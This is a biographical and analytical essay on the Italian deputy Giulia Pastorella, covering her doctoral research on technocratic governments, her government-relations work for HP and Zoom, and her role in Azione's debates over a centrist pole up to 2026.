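# Giulia Pastorella: from technology policy in Brussels to Italy's Chamber of Deputies

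## Education and research on technocratic governments

Giulia Pastorella (born in Milan on 5 June 1986) is an Italian politician who has sat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Italy's parliament, since 13 October 2022. She belongs to Azione, a liberal centrist party led by Carlo Calenda, and has served as its vice-president.

Before entering parliament, Pastorella spent most of her working life in government relations, also called public affairs or lobbying, which involves following legislation for a company and presenting the company's case to officials and legislators. She worked for the computer maker HP from December 2015 and, by January 2021, for the video-call company Zoom. In 2019 she stood for the European Parliament with +Europa, a pro-European liberal party. In 2021 she published a book on Italian emigration and, that autumn, won a seat on Milan's city council.

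According to the CV that Pastorella (2019) filed for the European election, she studied philosophy and modern languages at Oxford from 2005 to 2009 and won a translation prize there. From 2009 to 2011 she took a double master's in European affairs at Sciences Po in Paris and the London School of Economics (LSE), and won prizes for the best overall performance and the best dissertation. Between periods of study she held short jobs, including one in the archive of *Le Monde*, a summer job at a space policy institute in Vienna and, in 2012, nine months as a junior consultant at the public affairs firm Hanover Communications.

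Pastorella did her doctorate at the LSE from 2012 to 2016 on a scholarship from Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. She taught politics and international relations at the LSE and Sciences Po until December 2015, and started at HP that month, before submitting her thesis. Forbes put her on its 2016 list of thirty influential Europeans under thirty in law and policy, according to 5G Italy's short biography, *Giulia Pastorella*.

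### What makes a government technocratic

In a technocratic government, the prime minister is an unelected expert from outside the political parties, and such experts often run most of the ministries. In her doctoral thesis, *Technocratic Governments*, Pastorella (2016) used a test for technocrats from the political scientists Duncan McDonnell and Marco Valbruzzi. On taking office, a technocrat must never have held public office for a party, must never have joined one, and must have recognised expertise from outside party politics that is relevant to the post.

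Pastorella counts a cabinet as technocratic if its prime minister qualifies as a technocrat, whatever the share of party members among the other ministers. By that rule, ten of the thirty European countries she studied had a total of thirty-six technocratic cabinets between 1945 and 2015. Ten of those cabinets took office from 2009 on, according to her table, although her text gives the number as twelve.

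Pastorella's model case is Mario Monti's government, which took office in Italy on 16 November 2011, during the euro crisis. Monti was an economist and former European commissioner who had never been a party politician, and all his ministers were also independents. His mandate was broad enough to change policy, not just keep things running until an election as a caretaker would. His cabinet had more support in both houses than any other in the history of the Republic. Lucas Papademos, who became prime minister of Greece five days before Monti took office, was also an economist from outside the parties, but his ministers included party politicians and his mandate was short and narrow. The press called both governments technocratic. When Pastorella interviewed Monti in March 2014, he told her that the term "covers many different political arrangements".

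Much of the thesis chapter on definitions shows how imprecise the criteria for a technocratic government are. Independence from parties can be temporary, as it was for Monti, who ran in the 2013 parliamentary election. About half the ministers in António Guterres's Portuguese government of 1995 belonged to no party, yet it was still a party government. Expertise doesn't reliably distinguish technocratic governments either, since professors made up 43% of Italian ministers in the 1990s and most of them served in ordinary cabinets. How a leader takes office also matters. George Vasiliou, a businessman without a party, formed a cabinet of newcomers in Cyprus in 1988, but Pastorella excludes him because Cypriots had elected him president.

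Pastorella also looks at how such governments present themselves as neutral and competent, and as solving a problem rather than pursuing a programme. This captures something real about 2011, but it is hard to measure, and for her statistics she returns to the simple rule about the prime minister.

### The democratic objection

In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect representatives, who choose a government, and voters can remove both at the next election. Experts who never stood for office and need not stand next time don't face the same judgment from voters, and the parties that installed them can disown the results. The experts present their programme as what the situation requires, which makes anyone who opposes it look irresponsible, even though a pension cut has winners and losers whatever the minister's credentials. Critics in 2011 also argued that the EU, the International Monetary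 Fund or Germany had imposed the new governments in Rome and Athens.

In *Technocratic governments in Europe*, an article in *Political Studies*, Pastorella (2016) collects charges of this kind, largely from the press and blogs, because academics had written little on the question. The article has no dataset. She takes each charge and asks whether ordinary party governments are open to it too. She tests only the purest type of technocratic government, a cabinet made up entirely of non-party experts with the time and the mandate to change things, because she reasons that a charge that fails against this type must also fail against milder ones.

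She quickly dismisses the charge that such governments are unconstitutional. Italy's constitution allows ministers from outside parliament, and Greece's requires the president, if every other attempt to form a government fails, to ask the head of one of the country's highest courts to form a cabinet and hold elections. She adds that being constitutional proves only a little, because a government can be constitutional without being democratic.

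Pastorella's main reply to the objection that technocratic governments break the link between voters and government is that parliament must approve them in a confidence vote and can dismiss them, so voters keep indirect control. She adds that ministers in most European countries are appointed anyway, and that voters have similar difficulty removing a grand coalition. She also disputes the claim that technocratic governments are imposed from abroad. Portugal was under similar pressure in 2011 and its president favoured a technocratic government, but the parties chose an election. She concludes that outside pressure may make such a government more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

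The confidence vote is a strong argument, but it also undermines her reasoning from the pure type to the milder ones. Monti had a huge majority, while the Portuguese technocratic cabinets of 1978 and 1979, according to a description she quotes in her thesis, had no stable parliamentary support and faced opposition from the main parliamentary groups. That made them weaker than Monti's cabinet and more open to the objection.

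She concedes more on neutrality, writing that no minister is neutral and that it is fair to expect technocrats to admit it. But she rejects the narrower claim that technocracy is free-market economics in disguise. She argues that technocrats have an "ideology of method", a phrase she takes from earlier scholars, meaning that they pursue a given goal efficiently, and that the goal could just as well be communist. This seems to me to let the ministers off too easily, since disregarding who gains and who loses is already a position on distribution.

 

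Pastorella's later work is less categorical. In the article discussed below, she and Eri Bertsou accept that technocracy and free-market policy often go together in Western Europe. Alexiadou and Gunaydin (2018), in *Commitment or expertise*, treat it as an open question whether governments pick technocrats for their knowledge or for their commitment to market reform. They also note that European countries mostly got through the economic crises of the 1980s and 1990s by political battles and alliances, without giving experts the top posts.

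Pastorella fully accepts the Irish political scientist Peter Mair's argument that parties had stopped representing citizens to the state and now represented the state to citizens. She agrees that technocratic governments answer more to outside actors than to voters, decide fast in crisis mode, and blur the differences between parties, but she says party governments do the same and are better at hiding it. She therefore sees technocratic governments as a symptom of the decline of parties, not its cause. Ingrid van Biezen, a scholar of parties, had counted them among the challenges to elected politicians, but Pastorella blames the parties that vote them in.

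Pastorella writes that technocratic governments meet the standards of party democracy "only because those standards have been ...". This judgment is more damaging than the word "symptom" suggests, and a critic of technocratic governments could agree with it and still object to them.

### What citizens think of rule by experts

In *Technocratic attitudes*, published in *West European Politics*, Bertsou and Pastorella (2016) studied who favours rule by experts and why. They used the 2008 wave of the European Values Survey, with 26,227 respondents in the 27 countries then in the EU. Respondents rated, from very good to very bad, a system in which experts, not the government, decide what is best for the country. Bertsou and Pastorella grouped the answers as favourable or unfavourable and fitted a multilevel logistic model, which separates differences between individuals from differences between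 countries. About 17% of the variation lay between countries.

They report odds ratios, where 1 means no association and 0.5 means half the odds of a favourable answer. The ratio was 0.54 for belief in democracy as a system and 0.48 for trust in the national parliament, government and parties. So people who doubt democracy are more likely to favour experts, and so, separately, are people who distrust their politicians, even if they have nothing against democracy. Trust in the EU was associated with slightly higher odds, at 1.13. Education made no significant difference, which contradicts earlier work on Dutch voters.

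The largest country-level result was for formerly communist countries, where the odds of a favourable answer were 2.75 times as high. Bertsou and Pastorella attribute this to bad experience of party rule and the difficulty of building credible parties afterwards. Nostalgia for communism is a less likely explanation, because older people in those countries were no keener on experts than the young. Having lived under a technocratic government made no significant difference (odds ratio 1.09).

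The data stop before the euro crisis, so they cannot show what Europeans thought of Monti or Papademos. The paper acknowledges this and claims no causal effects. The question is also vague, since someone who approves of "experts" may be thinking of a central bank or the civil service, and approval of those is little evidence of how that person would view an unelected prime minister.

Later studies have worked on these gaps. Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, measured technocratic attitudes in nine European democracies. *Why do people like technocrats?* describes a survey experiment that varied whether a minister was an expert and whether the minister belonged to a party, then asked voters about the minister's skill at making informed policy and negotiating political support. It concludes that the perceived merits of expertise are only part of technocrats'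 appeal, which fits the 2008 finding on distrust.

### Why parties hand over power

In *Dodging the bullet* (*European Journal of Political Research*, 2018), Wratil and Pastorella argued that parties hand the premiership to a technocrat when a crisis means that governing would lose them so many votes at the next election, and leave so little room for their own policies, that office is no longer worth having. They examined 469 government formations in 29 European democracies between 1977 and 2013. Scandals and recessions made a technocratic prime minister more likely. The president's powers and the fragmentation or polarisation of the party system had no independent effect.

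An earlier version of the analysis forms a chapter of Pastorella's thesis, on a slightly different sample of 473 cabinets in 30 countries, and shows how it works. Only 26 of those cabinets, or 5.5%, were technocratic. Ordinary logistic regression is unreliable with so few cases, so she and Christopher Wratil used a version that corrects for the bias. They coded a scandal as present if election reports in two academic journals mentioned a major one before the cabinet took office, and a recession if the economy shrank in the year of appointment. With p as the probability that the new prime minister is a technocrat, their main estimate is:

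log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 1.99 × scandal + 1.08 × recession + controls

A scandal multiplies the odds of a technocratic government by about seven, and a recession by about three. Because those odds start low, a scandal raises the probability for an average cabinet by only about 8 percentage points and a recession by about 5. The effect can be much larger, as with Lamberto Dini's government in Italy in 1995, for which the "clean hands" corruption scandal raised the estimated probability by about 40 points. The controls show that a technocratic government is also more likely soon after another one. The estimated probability is about 23% immediately afterward and falls below 10% after three party cabinets in a row.

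The results held when the two authors left out each country in turn and when they switched to McDonnell and Valbruzzi's list of cabinets, which differs from theirs in seven cases. In *When are technocratic cabinets formed?* (2019), Brunclík and Parízek studied the same problem with different measures and judged the two sets of conclusions compatible.

The finding about institutions is less certain than the finding about crises. In the thesis, Pastorella warns that 26 cases may be too few to detect an effect of presidential power. Presidents also play an important part in her case studies, often through informal influence that indexes of formal powers do not measure. However, Pilet, Puleo and Vittori (2023) also found no apparent effect of institutions in a broader study of technocrats appointed to national governments. Pastorella concedes, too, that a third factor, such as a party system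 already in decay, could cause both the scandals and the appointment of technocrats.

Wratil and Pastorella conclude that parties choose technocrats to shift blame and recover credibility. Their statistics on when parties step aside are consistent with this motive but cannot establish it, and the interviews in the thesis are with technocrats and their advisers rather than with the parties that gave up power.

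If parties call in experts to escape punishment by voters, Pastorella's defence of technocratic governments in *Political Studies* is harder to sustain. She argued there that accountability survives because voters see through the arrangement and punish the parties behind it, but parties with this motive must expect to escape punishment at least some of the time. As evidence that they don't, she cites the Greek election of 2012 and the Italian election of 2013, when the main parties lost votes to new or protest parties, though she grants that nobody had yet gathered evidence across countries. The main parties had also been in charge as the crisis built up, so voters had reason to punish them even without the Monti and Papademos governments.

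## Government relations for HP and Zoom

Pastorella did government relations work for two agencies that lobby for clients and two technology companies that lobby on their own behalf.

| Dates | Employer | Post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January to September 2012 | Hanover Communications, London and Brussels | Junior consultant |
| December 2015 to November 2017 | HP, London | Government relations for the UK, the Nordic countries, Benelux and Italy |
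| November 2017 to April 2018 | HP, Brussels | Institutional relations for the EU and Italy |
| From April 2018 until at least spring 2019 | HP, Brussels | Global lead on cybersecurity and data policy |
| Some time between May 2019 and January 2021 | Weber Shandwick, Brussels | Associate director, technology and trade |
| From about January 2021 | Zoom | Director of EU government relations |

The Hanover and HP dates come from the CV that Pastorella filed for the European election of May 2019, which lists HP as her current employer. Her time at Weber Shandwick, an international communications agency, is harder to date. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Pastorella Giulia*, an undated biography from that period, places the agency after HP. AALEP's *Tracking Influencers in the News January 2021* (2021), a list of lobbying appointments drawn from Politico, lists her as joining Zoom from Weber Shandwick.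 She therefore changed jobs twice in about twenty months. AALEP's *Review of Appointments in 2020* doesn't mention her arrival at the agency, which may be because the review is only a selection or because she moved in 2019.

Other biographies are less clear about the order of her jobs. According to her biography for a 2021 Progressive Governance conference, she spent five years at HP before Zoom. Five years from December 2015 would leave no time for her job at the agency Weber Shandwick, so she must have spent less than that at HP, though at least about three and a half years. The Womentech and Milan city council biographies leave out Weber Shandwick. The omission matters a little because an agency lobbyist works for clients, and none of these biographies names hers. It is also unclear when she left Zoom. She was there in 2021, and by December 2023 the council's biography described the job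 in the past tense.

### What the work involved

Pastorella had written analyses and helped plan lobbying campaigns at Hanover. At HP she ran campaigns herself, on intellectual property, environmental law, 3D printing, cybersecurity, market access and Brexit. She also managed outside public affairs agencies and spoke for HP in trade associations. From April 2018 her job focused more on deciding what HP should say and less on persuading officials in particular countries. She designed global initiatives on cybersecurity and data, kept regional teams' campaigns consistent, and wrote analyses of geopolitical risk in which she suggested a position for the company.

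The subjects on the list all relate to HP's products, which after a corporate split in November 2015 were mainly personal computers and printers. Belgium charged makers of multifunction printers a levy to compensate authors for copying, and HP fought it as far as the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled a month before Pastorella arrived. Chemicals law determines which substances a manufacturer may put in a device, and circular economy rules on repair, reuse and recycling affect HP's ink cartridge business. HP was also moving into industrial 3D printers while the European Parliament debated who should be liable when a printed part fails. Brexit raised the prospect of separate British and European rules for the same laptop.

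In May 2020, as the pandemic made its product widely known, Zoom hired Josh Kallmer as head of global public policy (Zoom, 2020). He was its first lobbyist in Washington, according to AALEP. The Org reported that the company was then dealing with allegations of security and privacy lapses. Pastorella was appointed about eight months later. By then, two legal changes in Europe had directly affected American video-call companies like Zoom. The Court of Justice had struck down the main agreement under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States, and a new EU telecoms code had brought internet calling services under some of the rules for telephone operators.

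### The case for secure devices

Pastorella (2017) made HP's security argument at length in the *European Cybersecurity Journal*. The article was about endpoints, the devices that people use at the edge of a network, such as laptops, phones and office printers. Citing a Verizon report, she wrote that the share of breaches involving a user's device had more than doubled in six years, while attacks on servers and networks had declined. She was most worried about printers, which have processors, disks and operating systems much like a PC's. Only 53% of IT managers in an HP-sponsored survey recognised that criminals could attack printers. Pastorella disclosed the sponsorship in a footnote.

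The technical part of the article concerns firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and lets the operating system communicate with the hardware. If an employee opens an infected attachment, malicious code can alter the firmware. The next time the machine starts, the altered firmware runs first and controls what the operating system and other programs can do. Anti-virus software runs on top of the operating system and can't inspect the firmware. Removing the malicious code may require replacing the system board.

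Pastorella's remedy was "cyber-resilience", which means designing devices to detect attacks and recover from them, on the assumption that some will succeed. Her example was HP's own Sure Start, which uses a separate chip to check a computer's or printer's firmware before it runs. If the check fails, the chip restores the firmware from a copy that other software cannot reach. She wanted governments to make "security by default" central to their purchasing.

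The advice is sensible, but it is also a sales pitch. Her evidence that firmware attacks are severe is stronger than her evidence that they are common. Her cases are the CIH virus of the late 1990s, a rootkit (hidden malware that keeps control of a machine) called Mebromi from 2011, and another rootkit that the surveillance company Hacking Team was selling in 2015. These few cases are weak evidence of a fast-growing threat, and her claim of rapid growth relies on a forecast by the security company McAfee. In her main printer example, a hacker made machines at American universities print antisemitic flyers but did not take over their firmware.

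Others did take the printer problem seriously. *The Printer Security Problem* (2018), in Infosecurity Magazine, judged that office printers still had easily exploited and potentially damaging flaws, although HP's new rewards for finding such flaws partly prompted the article. In September 2018 researchers reported that a firmware rootkit called LoJax had been used in a real attack, and Pastorella cited LoJax in a later article. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2603300032* (2026), a paper on public procurement in the German parliament's lobby register, again warns about compromised firmware and printers, and cites HP's threat research.

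Pastorella and Simon Shiu, the head of HP's Security Lab, extended the case to manufacturing. They pointed out that a factory using 3D printers has to trust that nobody has tampered with a digital design before it becomes a physical part (Pastorella and Shiu, 2018). They also described HP's isolated laboratory for studying malware and its work on simulating attacks that nobody had yet launched. They concluded that "choosing the right device is already a security decision", a line that could also have served as marketing for HP. Her CV also lists a 2018 publication, *Chi ha paura dei dati?* ("Who's afraid of data?").

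### How a company could be heard on the Cybersecurity Act

The European Commission proposed the EU Cybersecurity Act in September 2017, two months before Pastorella took over HP's EU relations. The act would give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a permanent mandate and create a framework for voluntary security certification of digital products across the Union.

A single European certificate would benefit HP because manufacturers would no longer have to repeat tests in each country, but the choice of what to test mattered even more. HP already had a product with firmware that could detect tampering and repair itself. If a certificate for computers required such firmware, makers of cheaper machines might have to redesign theirs. HP would gain no such advantage from a scheme that tested only passwords and software updates.

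A company has several chances to put this case. The Commission normally consults the public before making a proposal of this size, and companies and trade associations reply in writing. A committee of the European Parliament then amends the proposal, and lobbyists offer its members explanations and sometimes draft wording. National governments negotiate their own version in the Council of the EU, so companies also brief national ministries. Pastorella had spent two years doing government relations in several of those countries, which would have helped. Parliament and the Council finally agree on a common text, as they did on this law in December 2018.

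Lobbying continues after the vote because a framework law leaves the technical content for later. ENISA drafts each certification scheme with the help of experts, and a stakeholder group advises on priorities. In June 2020, AALEP recorded that Eurosmart, an association of security manufacturers, had won a seat in that group. International standards bodies, in which HP also took part, write many of the specifications that certificates rely on.

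Pastorella doesn't specify in her CV which of these routes she used on this file, but she mentions constant contact with government cybersecurity agencies and the European institutions. Companies in the EU's Transparency Register, a public database of lobbying organisations, declare their estimated yearly spending on EU lobbying, the laws they track and the staff who hold passes to the Parliament. Entries don't include what a lobbyist asked for in a given meeting.

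Her public comments on the Act were favourable. In *Securing endpoint devices*, written for the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, she presented it as a way for governments to push industry towards better security. She complained that public agencies short of money had sometimes put cost and ergonomics ahead of built-in protection. She also noted that the voluntary schemes might one day become a condition for selling in Europe but raised no objection, and a company that expects to meet a standard more easily than its rivals has little reason to object.

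Her forecast was roughly right, though the obligation came from a different law. When the Cybersecurity Act took effect in June 2019, certification was still generally voluntary. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 set compulsory security requirements for most connected products sold in the EU, and its main obligations apply from December 2027.

### From lobbying to parliament

Defenders of a move like Pastorella's first point to expertise. Most legislators cannot judge claims about firmware or data transfers, so they depend on outsiders, and the best-informed outsiders often work for the companies concerned. Someone who has written a company's briefings can tell which objections are serious and knows whom to call in Brussels, which is useful in Italy because its digital law largely follows EU law. Mister Gadget, a technology podcast that interviewed her during the 2021 Milan campaign, presented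 her years with HP and Zoom as a qualification. Unlike the ministers in her thesis, she stood for election, and her public CV named HP.

People usually worry that a former lobbyist will do favours for old employers, but she may also sincerely keep seeing problems as the company did, which is harder to notice. If a deputy with Pastorella's background proposed that public tenders require self-repairing firmware, the rule could be good security policy and would also help HP. Nobody could tell from the text alone whether the proposal came from knowledge or loyalty. Old colleagues may also get meetings more easily than consumer groups or small competitors.

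According to the 2021 conference biography, Pastorella was Zoom's director for EU government relations and Azione's spokesperson on digital policy at the same time. This overlap is more awkward than her later move to parliament, because a company was paying her to influence digital rules while she spoke on the subject for a party. She was open about both roles, and one was European while the other was Italian. But they were not completely separate, because Azione's leader, Calenda, was then a member of the European Parliament.

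Neither her official biographies nor Mister Gadget's introduction mentions any criticism of her own move, but these sources are friendly to her, so the omission is weak evidence that nobody objected.

Conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with people who leave public service for industry. AALEP noted that when Aura Salla left the European Commission's in-house think tank to run Facebook's EU lobbying in 2020, she needed the Commission's permission and could not lobby on projects she had been responsible for. Salla later became a member of the European Parliament. For people who enter politics from industry, the main safeguard is disclosure. An Italian anti-corruption law of January 2019 requires parties to publish their candidates' CVs before an election, so voters can see who employed a candidate but not what she lobbied for.

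Italy went for decades without a general law on lobbying. In *Il digital lobbying tra nuova metodologia ed esigenze di regolamentazione*, Angelo Maietta describes lobbying as integral to government and parliamentary decisions, yet without a legal framework. Lobbyists disagree about much else but want legislation to make their work transparent, according to Creatori di Futuro's *Lobbying, una regolamentazione efficace necessita di una visione olistica*. The Chamber passed a lobbying bill in January 2022, but it lapsed when parliament dissolved later that year. The Chamber has had its own register since 2017, but it only requires people who lobby deputies on the Chamber's premises to sign up and report on their activity each year, so it does little about meetings held by video call.

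## From European candidate to Azione deputy and party officer

Pastorella first stood for office in May 2019, while still working for HP. BizJournal Liguria's *Elezioni europee, i candidati in Liguria* (2019) lists her fifth among nineteen candidates in the North-West constituency, on the list that +Europa shared with Italia in Comune, a party of mayors. Voters could write in up to three names, so a place near the top made a candidate more visible but did not entitle them to a seat.

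The list won 3.1% of the national vote, or 822,764 votes, according to Ipsos' *Elezioni europee 2019* (2019). That was roughly 250,000 votes short of the 4% it needed to win any seats. Before the election there had been talk of a joint list with the Democratic Party (PD), the largest party of the centre left, but +Europa pulled out. The PD's own list won 22.7%. Pastorella has faced the same choice between running alone and joining a stronger ally at every stage of her career since.

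### Azione and Milan's city council

The PD's list also carried the name of Siamo Europei ("We are Europeans"), a movement led by Calenda, so he and Pastorella were on competing lists in 2019. He left the PD that summer, when it agreed to govern with the populist Five Star Movement. In November his movement took the name Azione, according to the encyclopedia article *Action (Italian political party)*. The Milan city council's biography names Pastorella and Calenda among Azione's promoters, which suggests she joined at or near the start.

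The best statement of her reasons for joining Azione is in *Azione dipende da noi* ("Azione depends on us"), a motion for the party's 2025 congress (Azione, 2025). It is unsigned, but it calls for a new leader, and Pastorella was Calenda's only challenger. Its backers recall joining a party for the Italy that studies, works and produces and is tired of arguments between political fan clubs. The motion was written for a campaign five years later, and it doesn't explain why +Europa, which was also liberal and pro-European, no longer suited her.

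By 2021 she was Azione's spokesperson on digital policy and innovation, while working for Zoom. That October she won a seat on Milan's city council with the Riformisti, a list that included Azione and Italia Viva, former prime minister Matteo Renzi's party. The list backed the centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, who won re-election in the first round.

Sala had one place in his executive for the Riformisti. Blitz Quotidiano's *Milano, Giuseppe Sala pronta lista assessori* named Alessia Cappello of Italia Viva as the favourite and Pastorella as a possible substitute. Cappello got the job, and Pastorella became the leader of the Riformisti group in the council. A group leader speaks for the list in debates and negotiates with the mayor's other allies, but does not run a city department.

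Pastorella kept the council seat after entering parliament, since Italian law bars deputies from regional councils but not from city councils. She still led the group in December 2023. It is unclear whether she has stayed on the council, whose term runs until 2027.

### "Exit only"

In the same year, Pastorella published *Exit only. Cosa sbaglia l'Italia sui cervelli in fuga* ("What Italy gets wrong about the brain drain"), a book about the emigration of skilled Italians. She had lived abroad herself for most of the years since 2005. As the title suggests, she objects more to the migration being one-way than to Italians leaving.

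She restated the argument in June 2023 at an Azione meeting in Gallarate, near Milan. According to VareseNews' *Tanti "cervelli in fuga", pochi in arrivo* (2023), she objected both to calling emigrants traitors and to describing young people as helpless victims of circumstance. She said that emigration affected Italy as much as other large European countries, but was more serious there because Italy has few graduates to begin with and attracts few skilled foreigners to replace those who leave.

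The point about graduates is well founded, because in 2022 about 29% of Italians aged 25 to 34 had a degree, compared with about 42% across the EU, so the same number of departures takes a larger share of Italy's graduates. Anna Agosti, the local politician who moderated the meeting, added that emigrants can benefit by gaining new skills, but said the one-way flow keeps Italy from turning brain drain into brain circulation. She attributed this flow to difficulty getting a first job, insecure contracts, poor recognition of qualifications, low pay and little investment in research.

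Agosti's list also supports a rival explanation, that the one-way flow is mostly a symptom of a stagnant economy. Italian real wages have barely grown in thirty years. Higher pay in Munich draws engineers from Milan and keeps German engineers there, so Italy can't do much about arrivals and departures separately. On this view, the tax breaks that governments have offered in various forms since 2010 to workers who move to Italy make the move cheaper but don't improve the jobs.

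A more pessimistic reply is that the departures themselves do harm. If the people who leave are the ones most likely to start companies or demand better management, each departure makes Italy a little less attractive to the next graduate. This is compatible with Pastorella's insistence that emigrants choose freely, because a choice can benefit the emigrant and still harm the town they leave.

### The seat in the Chamber

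Mario Draghi, a former central banker, had been prime minister since February 2021 when parties in his coalition brought down his government in July 2022. In their *Patto repubblicano* (2022), Azione and +Europa presented themselves as the only parties that had never allied with populists and nationalists, and claimed that the "Draghi agenda" had been theirs before Draghi arrived. His government was technocratic by the test in Pastorella's thesis, since he had never joined a party or held office for one. Azione was now campaigning on the programme of a prime minister who had never sought votes, which answers part of the democratic objection to such governments.

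The pact lasted a few weeks. Calenda made an electoral agreement with the PD at the start of August and abandoned it within days, after the PD also allied with the Greens and the radical left. +Europa stayed with the PD, while Azione and Italia Viva formed a joint list, which the press called the Terzo Polo ("third pole").

Under the electoral law of the time, voters filled about three-eighths of the Chamber's seats in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes won. Parties that reached 3% of the vote shared the rest in proportion to their votes. On 25 September 2022 the joint list won 7.8% nationally, about 2.2 million votes, and 21 of the 400 seats. It won no single-member districts, so Pastorella was elected from the party list in Lombardy 1, the constituency covering Milan and its surroundings. Voters could not choose among the names on that list, so her election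 depended as much on her place on it, which the parties had decided, as on the votes.

A plan to merge Azione and Italia Viva collapsed in April 2023 in a public quarrel between Calenda and Renzi. The parties' joint group in the Chamber broke up that autumn. Pastorella stayed with Azione's deputies. OpenSanctions, a database of public officials, lists their group as Azione-Popolari Europeisti Riformatori-Renew Europe.

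### The challenge to Calenda

In the European election of June 2024, Azione ran separately from the joint list of Italia Viva and +Europa, as Eunews reported before the vote. Both lists missed the 4% threshold. In September the deputy Enrico Costa returned to Forza Italia, which Silvio Berlusconi founded and which is part of the governing centre right. He cited the party's liberal tradition and its position on justice, above all on separating the careers of judges and prosecutors, according to ANSA's *Enrico Costa lascia Azione a torna a Forza Italia* (2024). Three other prominent members, Mariastella Gelmini, Mara Carfagna and Giusy Versace, left Azione at around the same time.

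Pastorella then ran against Calenda for party secretary. A candidate needed signatures from at least 400 members by 31 January 2025, according to Azione's *Vademecum* (2025), a guide to the congress rules.

According to the motion, Azione on its own no longer seemed able to inspire confidence in voters or in people who had stopped voting. It was losing support in the centre-north and the big cities, where it had once done best. Quarrels with allies had wasted its ability to bring people together, which it had shown in the coalition that won Calenda about 20% in Rome's 2021 mayoral election. When members raised these problems internally, the leadership dismissed them or played them down.

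Much of the rest of the motion is about organisation. Its backers complained that a handful of people took all the decisions, appointed local officials and chose candidates whom the local groups didn't know. They wanted offices open to contest at every level, more money and autonomy for local branches, and a youth wing that elected its own coordinator. They also wanted the party to keep its constructive approach to other parties and avoid insults.

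Calenda won by 85.7% to 14.3%, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Action (Italy) leadership election*. The result showed clear support for him as leader, but it is weaker evidence of voters' views on strategy, because he too wanted Azione to stay outside both coalitions. By March 2026 the party had 10 deputies and 2 senators.

Pastorella stayed in the party leadership after her defeat. She was vice-president by June 2023. In an interview of 5 July 2026, Gaole (2026), in *Pastorella*, introduced her as deputy secretary, but on 9 September Gaole (2026), in *L'appello di Pastorella (Azione)*, called her vice-president. These are different posts, since Azione elects its secretary and president separately. Either she changed office that summer or one of the sources gives the wrong title.

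### The argument over a centrist pole

Italy's next general election is due in 2027, and most parties belong to one of two blocs. Giorgia Meloni's governing centre right includes Forza Italia and the nationalist Lega. The PD and the Five Star Movement lead the opposing bloc, the *campo largo* ("broad field"). Pastorella wants Azione to stay out of both and build a liberal, pro-European alliance.

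She took up the subject in June 2026, in Radio Radicale's *La nascita di un polo centrista* (2026), and again in her two interviews with Gaole for the newspaper *Il Riformista*. In September he said to her that Calenda was pulling out of the campo largo and asked which direction Azione was taking. She replied that Azione had never joined the campo largo and that the other parties had moved. She admitted that Calenda's remarks about a run-off might have confused people, but said the party's line was the same. She named +Europa and two small liberal parties, the Partito Liberaldemocratico and Ora, as possible partners.

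The 2025 motion called for Azione to win back at least the Terzo Polo's vote and bring in every Italian party close to Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament. Its backers thought that Azione would waste the opportunity and give up any ambition to lead the country if it either stood alone or settled into the campo largo.

| Election | List | Share of vote | Seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
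| Chamber, 2022 | Azione and Italia Viva | 7.8% | 21 |
| Chamber, 2022 | +Europa, allied with the PD | 2.8% | 2 |
| European Parliament, 2024 | Azione | 3.4% | 0 |
| European Parliament, 2024 | Italia Viva, +Europa and allies | 3.8% | 0 |

The 2024 results are the best evidence for her case. Together the two liberal lists won about 7%, which would have cleared the threshold comfortably. But adding their votes assumes that people who chose Calenda's list would also have voted for one that included Renzi, and after the 2023 quarrel some surely would not have.

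Others share her hope. Pina Picierno, a vice-president of the European Parliament, left the PD in June 2026 because she thought it no longer had room for reformists, and LaPresse's *Pina Picierno lascia il Pd* (2026) mentioned a possible move to Azione. In November Beppe Fioroni, a former minister who helped found the PD, said in il Giornale's *Beppe Fioroni* (2026) that he was betting on Azione and hoped for an independent party of the centre. In *Il centro che manca all'Italia non è moderato*, Volpi (2026) agreed that a space outside the blocs was taking shape, but warned that gathering a few leaders would not make it credible. He wanted it to include liberals who see federalism as a way to make public bodies efficient and accountable.

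Claudio Velardi, the editor of *Il Riformista*, declared the centre dead a week before Pastorella's September interview. There is plenty of evidence for his view. His newspaper counted fifteen centrist groups with three different strategies, and the one recent attempt to unite the two largest lasted less than a year as a political project. But more than two million people voted for the Terzo Polo in 2022, which suggests that the centre is weak more because of its parties than for lack of voters. Nobody can be sure how many of those people would vote for a centrist party again.

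Politicians in both blocs argue that centrists would achieve more by joining them. *Renzi chiama i riformisti* (Modica, 2026) reports that Renzi used his party's annual gathering in October 2026 to urge reformists to leave the centre right. Antonio Tajani, the leader of Forza Italia, answered that his party was the only centre. In il Giornale's *Il centrosinistra è morto* (2026), he had already invited liberals to join it. Such an invitation can offer a deputy with one main cause a place in a governing party that agrees with him on that cause, as Costa's move in 2024 shows.

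+Europa's 2022 result shows how a small party can benefit from joining a coalition. It fell below 3% and won no list seats, but two of its candidates won single-member districts with the votes of the whole centre left. The drawback is that a liberal party has to campaign for a coalition whose other members may disagree with it on Ukraine, the EU or public spending. Pastorella's own record is mixed. She rejects the blocs nationally, and the motion's rule applies only to national politics, but she entered Milan's council on a list that backed a centre-left mayor.

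How much a party loses by staying outside the two main coalitions depends on the electoral law. In 2022 the centre right won 237 seats, or 59% of the Chamber, with about 44% of the vote, largely by winning single-member districts against divided opponents. The Terzo Polo won 7.8% of the vote but only 5% of the seats. A more proportional law with a low threshold would narrow that gap. With a run-off between the two leading coalitions, or bonus seats for the winner, a third force might keep its deputies, but the winner would have a majority without them. If no coalition won a majority, even fifteen deputies could decide who governs.

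Meloni's majority has been working on a new law, which the Chamber was debating on 8 October 2026, according to Adnkronos' *La scena che sorprende alla Camera* (2026). Roberto Vannacci, a former general on the nationalist right, accused Meloni of using it to help Azione. Pastorella told Gaole that this reading was self-serving, since the amendments in question would benefit several parties, mostly in opposition. Her answer is fair but incomplete, because Azione was still among the parties that stood to gain.

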